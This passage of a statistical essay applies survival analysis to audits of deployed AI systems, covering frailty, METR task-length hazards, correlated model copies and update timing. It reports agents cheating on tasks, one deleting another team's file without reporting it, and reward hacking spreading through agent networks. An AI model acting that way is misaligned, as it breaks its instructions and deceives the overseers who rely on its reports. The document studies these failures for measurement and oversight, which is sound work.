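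Pan and colleagues allow for the excess variation by multiplying the standard error by √2.03, which raises it from 0.011 to 0.016. The evidence that Waymo had improved was already borderline before this correction. With it, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's monthly change runs from a fall of 5.1% to a rise of 1.0%, so the data no longer support a claim of improvement. The table gives the corrected results for all four companies.

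| Company | Disengagements | Variance relative to Poisson | Monthly change in rate per mile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

An earlier analysis of the same events was more favourable to Waymo. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, modelled each car separately, using the exact date of each disengagement. They found that Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles over the two years. They also found almost no difference between cars in how prone they were to disengagements.

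That test does not rule out the excess variation that Pan and colleagues found, because it looks for lasting differences between cars, and a bad software release affects the whole fleet in the same month. Some of the variation may also reflect real changes in the rate over time. A flexible curve fitted Waymo's data clearly better than any of the three standard formulas that Hong and colleagues tried, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Waymo's rate may therefore have risen and fallen during the study, and a constant or steadily falling rate would not describe that well.

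There is also little evidence for Pony AI's steep improvement. Hong and colleagues note that all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very few miles, which made its early disengagement rate extremely high.

A disengagement is also an imperfect sign of failure, because it often depends on the test driver. A driver who comes to trust the car may take over less often, which would lower the rate even if the car had not improved. Pan and colleagues point out that the measure misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. Both analyses measure time by calendar date, and companies can update their software throughout. A falling rate therefore describes the progress of a testing programme rather than the ageing of one fixed system.

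### Records that resemble audit intervals

Before December 2017, California's reports gave only the number of disengagements in each month. Hong and colleagues left out those years because their method used exact dates. But monthly totals are enough for a Poisson model, because the expected total depends only on the rate added up over the month. Pan and colleagues converted the later exact dates to monthly totals. If a company gives totals for each car, the totals also show the month of a car's first disengagement, which is an interval-censored failure time.

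*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) is the closest example with language models. Facchini had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to the models. A year later, two of the four models audited in September 2025 had been retired and one was no longer available through the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

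For this fourth model, the change in behaviour is interval-censored between September 2025 and September 2026. The start of the bias is left-censored because the bias was already there at the first audit. Facchini compares the size of the bias between audits but does not estimate failure times, and four models would be far too few to do so. Larger datasets may become possible because New York City has required independent bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. Each audit is valid for up to a year, so some tools should by now have had several.

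Other studies record when people discovered a failure or acted on it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covers 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. Among the recalled devices, the median time from approval to recall was 458 days. The median for all 903 devices is unknown because most had not been recalled.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* handles this censoring correctly by estimating the share of devices still free of recalls over time. But a recall is an administrative decision that may come long after the fault began. Using the recall date as the failure time would be the same error as dating the Philadelphia tip by the day the police heard about it.

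*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines the delay between a failure and its discovery in an eight-week study of one agent system in regular use. The data leave out failures that were still hidden when the study ended, so "truncated" would be a more accurate description of the delays than the paper's term, "right-censored". The recorded delays are therefore too short on average, and an operator who used them to estimate when failures began would place the start too late.

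*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes using Cox models to predict when agents will fail, but labels its survival curves a hypothesis. Other researchers have fitted Weibull curves to task results from the evaluator METR, measuring time by how long a human needs for the task (described in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*).

No published study appears to have fitted an interval-censored survival model, with or without a neural network, to repeated audits of deployed AI systems. Researchers could already begin testing these methods on conversations in which the exact round of failure is known. They could keep only what an auditor checking after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 would have seen, then compare the resulting estimates with those from the full log. This would measure how much worse the estimates become when the exact round is hidden, provided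 that every check is accurate and follows a fixed schedule. It would not show how well the methods work when operators choose when to audit or when audits miss failures.

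## Does a falling failure rate mean that systems grow safer with age?

The Weibull curve fitted to the 100 audited systems has a shape k of about 0.81, so its hazard falls with age. But the hazard of a group can fall while the hazard of every system in it stays the same or rises. Even an exact estimate of k would therefore not show that a system with a clean first year has become safer and needs fewer audits.

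### Fragile systems fail first

Suppose 30% of the systems are fragile, with a constant hazard of 0.1845 per month, and the other 70% are sturdy, with a constant hazard of 0.026. The expected share still clean after t months is

S(t) = 0.3 exp(−0.1845t) + 0.7 exp(−0.026t)

At the four audits this gives 0.82, 0.70, 0.61 and 0.55, almost exactly what the auditors observed, although no system becomes safer. The fragile systems fail sooner, so they make up a shrinking share of those that remain: 30% at deployment, 14% after six months and 6% after a year. The average hazard among the remaining systems therefore falls from 0.074 to 0.036 per month over the year.

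Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe this effect for people, animals and machines: those at highest risk tend to die or drop out first, so the pattern for the whole population can differ surprisingly from the pattern for any individual. Statisticians call the hidden difference between units frailty. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* explains it as the combined effect of all the unobserved variables on a unit's hazard. The usual model gives each system a fixed multiplier Z:

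h(t | Z) = Z × h₀(t)

The group's hazard at age t is h₀(t) times the average Z of the systems that have not yet failed. That average falls over time because systems with a high Z tend to fail earlier. The group's hazard therefore falls if h₀ is constant, and it can fall even if h₀ rises slowly.

An extreme example shows how misleading a falling failure rate can be. Every system has a Weibull shape of 2, so its hazard rises in proportion to its age. The scale η is 1.2 months for 11% of the systems, 5.2 months for 20% and 24 months for 69%. The table compares this population with the other two explanations.

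| | Observed | All alike, hazard falls (k = 0.81) | Two groups, constant hazards | Three groups, rising hazards (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean at month 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Clean at month 6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clean at month 9 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Clean at month 12 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Group hazard at month 12 | – | 0.042 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Group hazard at month 24 | – | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.083 |

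All three fit the first year but differ in the second. In the last case, an operator who trusted the falling curve and cut back on audits after month 12 would do so just as the hazard began to double.

Auditing more systems in the same way would not identify the cause, because each system contributes at most one failure time, and an analyst cannot tell from that whether the system was fragile or unlucky. A population of identical systems could produce the same curve as the two groups if each system's hazard fell from 0.074 to 0.036 along the same path. With enough systems, an analyst could rule out these particular groups and scales, but not frailty in general.

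The two explanations lead to different predictions about a restart. Suppose the operator redeploys the 54 systems that were clean at month 12, each from its original configuration. If the systems are all alike and grow safer with age, a restart returns them to the early months, when the failure rate is highest, and about 10 of the 54 should fail within a quarter. If there are two groups with constant hazards, nearly all of the 54 are in the lower-hazard group, and only about 5 should fail in that time.

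### How much AI models differ

AI systems differ enough for frailty to matter. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the safety testing company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

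Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. This imprecision makes the order of the best models uncertain, but it is far too small to explain the almost eightyfold difference between the highest and lowest rates.

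These are rates per run, not hazards over months of use, but they show how quickly selection could lower a failure rate. Suppose a company's agents are split equally among five models with cheating rates of 0.8%, 4.1%, 8.0%, 50.9% and 62.8%, and each agent has the same chance of cheating on every run. On the first run, 25% of the agents cheat. Of those that have not yet cheated, 16% do so on the second run and 10% on the third. The rate falls by more than half over three runs, although no agent changes its behaviour.

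If the company records which model each agent uses, it can see that the failure rate is constant within each model. The record has to be specific. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so an entry of "Gemini 4" would hide a more than twofold difference. Rates can also differ with tools, instructions and kinds of task, some of which an operator may never think to record.

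### The dispute over METR's tasks

Researchers have debated this problem using data on AI agents. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task takes a human. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, and an agent's time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its success rate passes 50%. Failure here means not completing the task, which doesn't necessarily involve misbehaviour.

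Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard per minute of human task time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The model implies that the horizon for 80% success is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the horizon for 50%. METR had estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, which gives a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the estimates were.

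Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans attempting the tasks. Hamilton took the values below 1 to mean that agents overcome problems as they go along, and the lower human value to mean that humans do so better. But Hamilton noted that the Weibull curve fitted better than METR's own type of curve for seven language models and worse for seven others. Hamilton also cautioned that the data cannot separate the effects of length and difficulty, because long tasks tend to be hard.

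In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up the constant hazard as a default because k was significantly below 1 for every model. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 3 seconds. Ord added that METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and that the data don't favour either curve.

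Those horizons describe how often an agent completes a typical task of a given length. Estimating them requires no theory of what happens during the task, unlike the claim that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Ord's 2025 paper discusses this difference in a footnote. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging their curves makes the hazard appear to decline even if it is constant within every task.

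Zhao turned that warning into a proof in November 2026. METR's curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Zhao proved that any such curve with β of 1 or less is an average of constant-hazard curves, and so is any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. If each task has its own frailty and a Weibull hazard with shape k, frailty can only make the fitted shape smaller than k. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with any k from 0.6 upwards, including a hazard that rises during every task. In one simulation by Zhao, the hazard was constant within every task and the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, lower than the values Hamilton found for leading models.

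A handful of finite frailty values can match a falling curve at the few task lengths that anyone has measured, as the three groups above show. Tasks would have to differ more, perhaps implausibly, to match the curve exactly at every length. For METR's curve, the average frailty would then have to be infinite whenever k is greater than β, which means that a few tasks would be almost impossible at any length.

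The choice between two similar curves also affects the conclusion. When Zhao fitted METR's type of curve to the older of two data releases, β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models, including 1.11 for GPT-5. No mixture of constant or falling Weibull hazards can produce a curve with β above 1, so within the frailty model these results imply a rising hazard. Hamilton fitted METR data about equally well with a different formula, and those fits allow a falling hazard.

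Even without frailty, the data would be weak evidence of what happens during a task. Each run shows only whether the agent completed a task of a certain length, so it resembles current status data, with task length in place of age at the audit. But a chatbot audited at three months was once one month old, whereas METR never observes the same task at two lengths. The comparison works only if a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. The assumption fails if, for example, long tasks need knowledge that the agent either has or lacks from the start.

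### What a second run adds

METR runs each agent on the same task several times, and Zhao uses the extra runs to separate frailty from a changing hazard. For the same success rate, more agreement between runs means that tasks of the same length differ more in difficulty. An agent that completes 60% of tasks of one length would succeed twice in a row on 36% of them if they were all equally difficult for it, and on 60% if it could always do some and never the others.

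The amount of agreement also determines k. With frailty Z, the agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where s is a constant. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that two runs both succeed is the square of this:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of completing one task that is 2^(1/k) times as long, with the same frailty. Because this holds for every value of Z, it also holds on average:

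P(both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If k is 2, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding once at a 1.4-hour task. The analyst can therefore measure how often a system succeeds twice at tasks of one length, find the longer length at which its single-run success rate is the same, and calculate k from the ratio of the two lengths.

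Suppose an agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks and its curve has a β of 0.8. It would succeed in both of two runs on 43% of those tasks if k were 0.8, on 46% if k were 1, and on 53% if k were 2. The single-run curve is the same in all three cases. The gap between 43% and 46% is small, so detecting a slightly falling hazard would take many tasks.

Part of the method works without the Weibull formula. If the average hazard from the start of a task never increases with the task's length, the matching task must be at least twice as long at every point on the curve. A length ratio reliably below 2 is therefore evidence against a constant or falling hazard.

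### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. They share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check of the first. The results are estimates of 1/k, which is above 1 when the hazard falls and below 1 when it rises.

No model's 95% interval for 1/k was entirely above 1 in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence, so the repeated runs gave no evidence that hazards fall during a task. Many intervals were entirely below 1 for the frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. For GPT-5 in TH1.0, for example, pairs of runs from different batches gave an estimate of 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which corresponds to a k of about 3.3. The table gives the number of frontier models whose whole interval was below 1.

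| Runs and tasks used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | No estimate | 0 of 6 |

In TH1.1 the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when the tasks are split by how METR obtained the human times. Smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates themselves also change. The median of 1/k across the models Zhao could analyse was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated times, though the three medians cover somewhat different sets of models. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or a mix of task types that changes with task length might be responsible, but could not confirm either.

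Random errors in measured times would push 1/k up and hide a rising hazard. Several other problems could create the appearance of one:

- Runs launched together may succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault. This raises the rate of double success and pushes 1/k down. Pairs from different batches avoid it, unless the cause lasts from one batch to the next.
- METR may have repeated some tasks more often because of how earlier runs went. Depending on the rule, this can distort the estimate in either direction.
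- The range of difficulty may change with length. The method assumes that frailty is unrelated to human time, which is doubtful in view of Hamilton's point that long tasks tend to be hard.

Correlation between runs could explain the TH1.0 results only if it were substantial. Zhao calculates that moving an estimate to 1 would take a correlation of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the model. The measured excess within batches was 0.17 for these models, but its interval of −0.43 to 0.82 is too wide to rule out a correlation that large. The pairs from different batches therefore provide most of the evidence.

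Even if all the assumptions hold, a k above 1 could have two explanations. The hazard may rise during a task because early mistakes cause later ones, or tasks that take humans twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, without any change in the hazard during the task. Distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that stop the same task at several lengths and repeat each version. For now, the repeated runs cast doubt on the claim that the hazard declines, but they are weaker evidence that it rises.

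### Separating ageing from frailty in audits

Audits of deployed systems check the same system at months 3, 6, 9 and 12, so the analyst doesn't need the prefix assumption that METR's data requires. Frailty remains a problem, and the easiest way to reduce it is to include covariates. If the fragile systems are those with web access, for example, separate curves for systems with and without it will show two constant hazards.

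A covariate's hazard ratio can also reveal frailty that nobody recorded. Suppose web access doubles the hazard of every system in both groups, fragile and sturdy, at every age. Fragile systems with web access fail even sooner than those without it, so the systems with web access that haven't failed after a year are almost all sturdy. The hazard ratio between systems with and without web access therefore falls from 2 at deployment to 1.55 at month 12. It would stay at 2 if the systems differed only in web access, even if their hazards fell with age.

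Zhao cites work by the economists Chris Elbers and Geert Ridder (1982) and James Heckman and Burton Singer (1984), which showed that covariates can separate frailty from a changing hazard even when each unit has only one recorded time. The result depends on proportional hazards within each system and on conditions on how frailty is distributed. An analyst who sees the ratio shrink from 2 to 1.55 cannot tell from that alone whether frailty caused the drop or web access became less dangerous.

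Repeated deployments of the same system give more direct evidence. Suppose the operator deploys each of the 100 systems twice, each time with the same model version, tools and instructions and an empty memory, and audits both deployments for a year. If the systems are all alike, two deployments of the same system are no more likely to have the same outcome than deployments of two different systems, so both or neither will fail in about 50 of the 100 pairs. With the fragile and sturdy groups, the outcomes will match in about 67 pairs. The standard error is about 5 pairs, so 100 pairs would usually be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

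If frailty and ageing are both present, the analyst can also estimate k as Zhao did, by comparing the chance that both deployments are clean with the survival curve for one deployment. With constant hazards, the chance that two three-month deployments are both clean equals the chance that one six-month deployment is clean, which is 0.70 in the example. Audits of each deployment would also show whether one failed early and the other late, whereas two runs of a METR task always have the same length. According to Zhao, the economist Bo Honoré proved in 1993 that such repeated histories can separate frailty from a changing hazard without the earlier conditions on how frailty is distributed.

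Before seeing any results, the operator should choose which systems to deploy twice, because repeating only the systems that failed would overstate how fragile the population is. A second deployment a year after the first involves different users and websites, so the two may give different results even if the system hasn't changed. Running both at once avoids this, but both deployments then face the same outages and attacks and may fail together for reasons unrelated to frailty.

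## Do a thousand copies of one model count as a thousand observations?

Deploying the same system twice helps separate frailty from ageing. But the two outcomes tend to agree, so the second deployment adds less information about systems in general than deploying a different system would. This matters for AI because an operator can easily deploy a thousand copies of one model.

The interval likelihood multiplies one probability per system. This is correct only if systems fail independently given their covariates, as Wang and colleagues assume for their network. Copies of one model share its weights and often its prompts, tools and updates. A flaw in any of these can make many copies fail for the same reason, and the likelihood then counts those failures as independent observations.

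### How often copies fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks. In each pair, one agent handed its work to the other. An agent failed if it broke a fixed requirement. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If they had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. Both actually failed on 36.3%, or 90% of the tasks where at least one failed.

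The handoff might explain some of this, because a bad result from the first agent gives the second one bad input. But in another part of the study, two copies never saw each other's work, and both failed on about 84% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

These figures probably overstate the correlation between deployed copies, because both agents in a pair received the same tasks, and any model can fail a hard task. The overlap was still 79% when the second agent ran a different company's model. Copies that serve different users would have fewer tasks in common.

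### The design effect

Suppose an auditor checks m copies and records 1 for a failed copy and 0 for a clean one. If the probability of failure is p and every pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance of the share that failed is

[p(1 − p)/m] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent systems. The second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The design effect grows with m because each copy is correlated with m − 1 others.

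With 1,000 copies and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The copies therefore provide as much information as about 20 independent systems (1,000/51). Adding more copies hardly helps, because this effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. If 18% of the copies have failed by month 3, treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 20%. Accounting for the design effect widens the interval to 1% to 35%.

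MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that even very small correlations matter in large groups. A ρ of 0.001 would be hard to notice, but it would halve the information in a thousand copies.

The formula assumes that clusters are of equal size and that all pairs within a cluster have the same correlation (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*). Here a cluster is all the copies of one model. Different clusters must also be independent. The formula applies to the variance of a share or an average, and is hard to apply to failure times because censoring hides many of them. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* suggests calculating ρ from whether each unit has failed, which an auditor could do at each audit date.

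The same total number of copies carries less information when it is split unevenly between models. With a ρ of 0.05, ten models with 100 copies each give as much information as 168 independent systems. If one model has 910 copies and the other nine have 10 each, a simple average over all copies gives only as much information as 24 independent systems. Giving less weight to each copy of the dominant model raises this to 82.

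Whether a thousand copies count as 20 observations or a thousand also depends on the question. Suppose each copy fails only because of something in its own tasks. The copies then count as nearly a thousand observations for estimating this model's failure rate in this setting, because the shared weights are part of what the operator wants to measure, but as 20 for predicting how other models will fail. Events that affect many copies at once lower the count for both purposes. For example, forty failures caused by a faulty update in March show the effect of only one faulty update.

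For the second purpose, ρ measures how much models differ, so an operator with only one model cannot estimate it. The five cheating rates used earlier from Gray Swan's tests range from 0.8% to 62.8% and imply a ρ of 0.36 for a single run. A thousand copies of one model would then give less information than three independent systems. Those five rates include the best and worst of the 20 models tested, so 0.36 is probably too high for a typical set of models, but 0.05 could easily be too low.

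Differences in covariates can also look like correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the correlation between repeated judgments by the same model. Two reasoning models had much higher correlations than the others only when the calculation combined correct and incorrect responses. An auditor should likewise calculate ρ among systems with similar tools and tasks.

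The effective sample size can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose the failure rate averages 1% across models. A thousand independent systems would all avoid failure only about once in 23,000 trials, while 20 independent systems would do so 82% of the time. If the models' failure rates follow a beta distribution with a ρ of 0.05, a thousand copies of one model have an effective sample size of about 20, but all thousand copies of a randomly chosen model avoid failure only 47% of the time. Many models in such a population have failure rates close to zero, so the absence of failures among one model's copies is weak evidence about the next model.

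Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 458 tests that find no harm can shift the odds tenfold in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. The calculation assumes that the tests are roughly independent, so testing 458 copies that share a flaw would not be enough.

### Failures that spread

A shared defect can make copies fail together even if they never interact. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that failures can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The agents were arranged in 12 networks of 256, and each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat every time.

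Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent followed the planted cheater's example.

Neighbours may also behave alike because they run the same model and face the same faulty test. Vaid's other experiments give clearer evidence of influence, because they changed what agents saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a team's record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

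The 20,111 "agents" are sessions of far fewer models, and 16,129 of them used GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent in a network is counted again in every round. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after seeing an accepted cheat, so the rate at which cheating spreads in one model may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

When failures spread, an agent's hazard depends on which neighbours have already failed. In a Weibull model the hazard depends only on the system's age, and a Cox network adds only the covariates the analyst supplies. A Weibull curve fitted to first failures among connected agents could therefore have a k above 1 even if no agent becomes riskier on its own. The curve would then be wrong for agents that work alone.

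Pan and colleagues describe a model that includes the influence of other units:

hᵢ(t) = hᵢ⁰(t) + ∑ hᵢⱼ(t)

Here hᵢ⁰ is system i's own hazard, and hᵢⱼ is the hazard added by earlier failures of system j. In a simulation of a self-driving car's perception modules, models without the added terms fitted worse. A simpler option is to use the number of failed neighbours as a covariate that changes over time.

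Both options are harder with audits. If two neighbours fail between the same two audits, the auditor doesn't know which failed first or whether it influenced the other, so the likelihood has to average over the possible orders. An operator can make the problem easier by keeping some copies isolated, so that failures can't spread between them, though a shared defect would still make them fail together.

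### When an update changes every copy

If an update reaches all copies on the same day, the choice of clock affects the estimate. Suppose an operator deploys 100 systems with version A, and 30 fail in the first six months. The other 70 receive version B at month 6, and 14 of them fail by month 12. The table shows what each treatment of the update implies for a new system deployed with version B.

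| Treatment of the update | Apparent finding | Predicted failures in the first six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clock continues, version ignored | Hazard falls with age (Weibull k = 0.70) | 30% |
| Clock restarts, versions pooled | One curve for both versions | 26% |
| Clock restarts, versions separate | Version B is safer | 20% |
| Clock continues, version as a covariate | Depends on the assumed baseline hazard | 20% if the baseline is constant |

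The last row has no firm answer because every system changed version at the same age. Version B may be safer, or the systems that survived version A may have been older or sturdier. To tell which, the operator needs some systems that start with version B, not more copies. If 20% of them fail in their first six months, version B is probably safer, while 30% would suggest age or selection.

Unless the update replaced nearly everything that could cause a failure, the analyst should therefore keep measuring time from deployment, enter the version as a covariate and ask the operator to stagger updates. An analyst who has both the deployment and update dates can also measure time from the update and compare the results.

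The operator should also audit systems just before an update. Suppose a system is clean at month 6, receives version B at month 8 and has failed by month 9. If the old version has a constant monthly hazard a and version B has a constant monthly hazard b, the probability of failing in that interval is 1 − exp(−2a − b), and the auditor cannot tell which version failed. An audit at month 8, just before the update, would show whether the old version had already failed.

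Some agents may eventually update themselves. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change as a repair with its own version number. Copies that started out identical could then become different systems, each with its own history.

### Systems that enter the data late

In the example, 70 systems enter version B's record when they are six months old, only because they survived version A. Such data are left-truncated, as is a record that covers only the agents still in service on a given date.

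If a system enters at age V and fails in the interval (L, R], Wang and colleagues give its contribution to the likelihood as

[S(L) − S(R)] / S(V)

Dividing by S(V) gives the probability of failing in the interval for a system that has already survived to V.

Suppose 100 systems enter the study at age six months with no failures so far, and 26 have failed by age 12 months. If the hazard is constant, the estimate corrected for late entry is −ln(0.74)/6, or 0.050 per month. An analyst who ignores the late entry divides by 12 instead and gets 0.025, half the correct value.

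The correction requires the auditor to confirm at entry that a system has never failed. If the operator repaired a failed system and deleted the evidence, the auditor would wrongly count it as a survivor. The age at entry must also be unrelated to how soon the surviving systems fail. Even then, the data contain no information about failures in the first six months, and a Weibull curve covers that period only by assumption.

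### Methods for related copies

One way to represent shared defects is to give each model a random effect, a frailty u that all its copies share. The likelihood for one model with copies j is then

∫ ∏ⱼ [S(Lⱼ)^u − S(Rⱼ)^u] f(u) du

Raising S to the power u multiplies the cumulative hazard by u. Given u, the copies fail independently, so their probabilities multiply. The integral averages this product over the distribution f(u). *Deep Neural Networks for Semiparametric Frailty Models via H-likelihood* (2023) adds a shared frailty to a neural network, but for right-censored data.

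*Copula-based Semiparametric Regression Method for Bivariate Data under General Interval Censoring* (Sun and Ding, 2019) instead uses a copula, a function that joins two survival curves into a joint probability. Sun and Ding designed the method for pairs, such as a patient's two eyes, so a thousand copies would need a different version.

An analyst can also fit the usual model and correct only the standard errors. For trials that assign whole groups to a treatment, *Improving sandwich variance estimation for marginal Cox analysis of cluster randomized trials* (2022) explains that a Cox model can give a valid estimate of the average effect while treating units as independent, but its variance must allow for correlation within groups. One way to estimate that variance is to resample whole model families:

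1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. A family may appear more than once.
2. Include all the copies in each family drawn.
3. Fit the survival model again.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the estimates as the standard error.

Resampling whole families works only if there are enough of them. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, about 20 clusters if they are equal in size and 42 more generally. Five families allow only 126 different resamples, and any given family is missing from about a third of the draws. Methods for clustered interval-censored data can have the same limitation. *Rank estimation for the accelerated failure time model with partially interval-censored data* (2025) assumes far more clusters than units in each, but AI fleets often have many copies of a few models.

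Different families may not be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Grouping models by company would account for some of this correlation but would leave even fewer clusters.

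To test predictions for new models, the analyst should leave whole models out of training. If copies of one model appear in both the training and test data, a network can learn that model's failure rate and seem accurate without learning why models differ. With the five cheating rates above, it could predict the rate of each model it had seen almost perfectly. But predicting each model's rate from the average of the other four gives an average error of 32 percentage points.

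### When a simple Weibull model is enough

A deep network can learn the effects of covariates that vary among copies of the same model. If half of a thousand copies have web access, comparing the two halves removes the effect of their shared weights. But if all the systems with web access are copies of model A and all the others are copies of model B, no network, however large, can separate the effect of web access from the effect of the model.

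Model features, such as size or training method, are harder to learn from. Five models give only five combinations of these features, and a flexible network can fit all five perfectly with many different rules. The simulations of networks for interval-censored data described earlier mostly used 500 to 1,000 independent units. With 100 copies of each model, matching the information in 500 independent units would take about 30 models at a ρ of 0.05 and about 180 at 0.36. These figures are only a rough guide because the design effect applies to the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a network.

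With only a few AI models, a Weibull model is the better choice. It can have one shape k for all of them, a separate scale η for each, and one or two covariates that vary among copies. A Cox neural network is worth trying when many copies have failed under varied tools and tasks and the operator wants predictions for those same AI models. For predictions about new AI models, a network is the better choice only if it predicts failures better than the Weibull model on several AI models left out of training.

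## When can the timing of audits be ignored, and when does it bias the estimate?

The interval likelihood assumes that the dates of the last clean audit and the first failed one were fixed in advance, whether the analyst fits a Weibull curve or a neural network. In practice, audit dates often depend on other events, such as a customer complaint, an operator postponing an inspection, or an upcoming model version. Some of these don't affect the estimate, but others bias it, and auditing more systems doesn't remove the bias.

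### What the interval likelihood assumes

If an agent was clean on day 90 and had failed by day 180, the interval likelihood uses only the fact that T lies between those dates. This is correct under independent censoring, which *Fast approximations of pseudo-observations in the context of right-censoring and interval-censoring* writes as

P(T ≤ t | L = l, R = r) = P(T ≤ t | l < T ≤ r)

The left side is the probability that the agent had failed by t, given that its audits fell on l and r. The right side is the probability of the same event, given only that the agent failed between those dates. If the two are equal for every t, the audit dates provide no further information about when in the interval the agent failed.

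Oller, Gómez and Calle (2003), in *Likelihood inferences with interval–censored data*, proved that an equivalent condition holds in the other direction, from the failure date to the interval. The auditors must be equally likely to record the interval (90, 180] for any two failure dates inside it, such as day 100 and day 170. If a failure on day 100 would have brought them in on day 105, the condition does not hold.

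*Boosting methods for interval-censored data with regression and classification* (2026) describes as standard practice Du and Sun's weaker version, which requires this only among systems with the same covariates.

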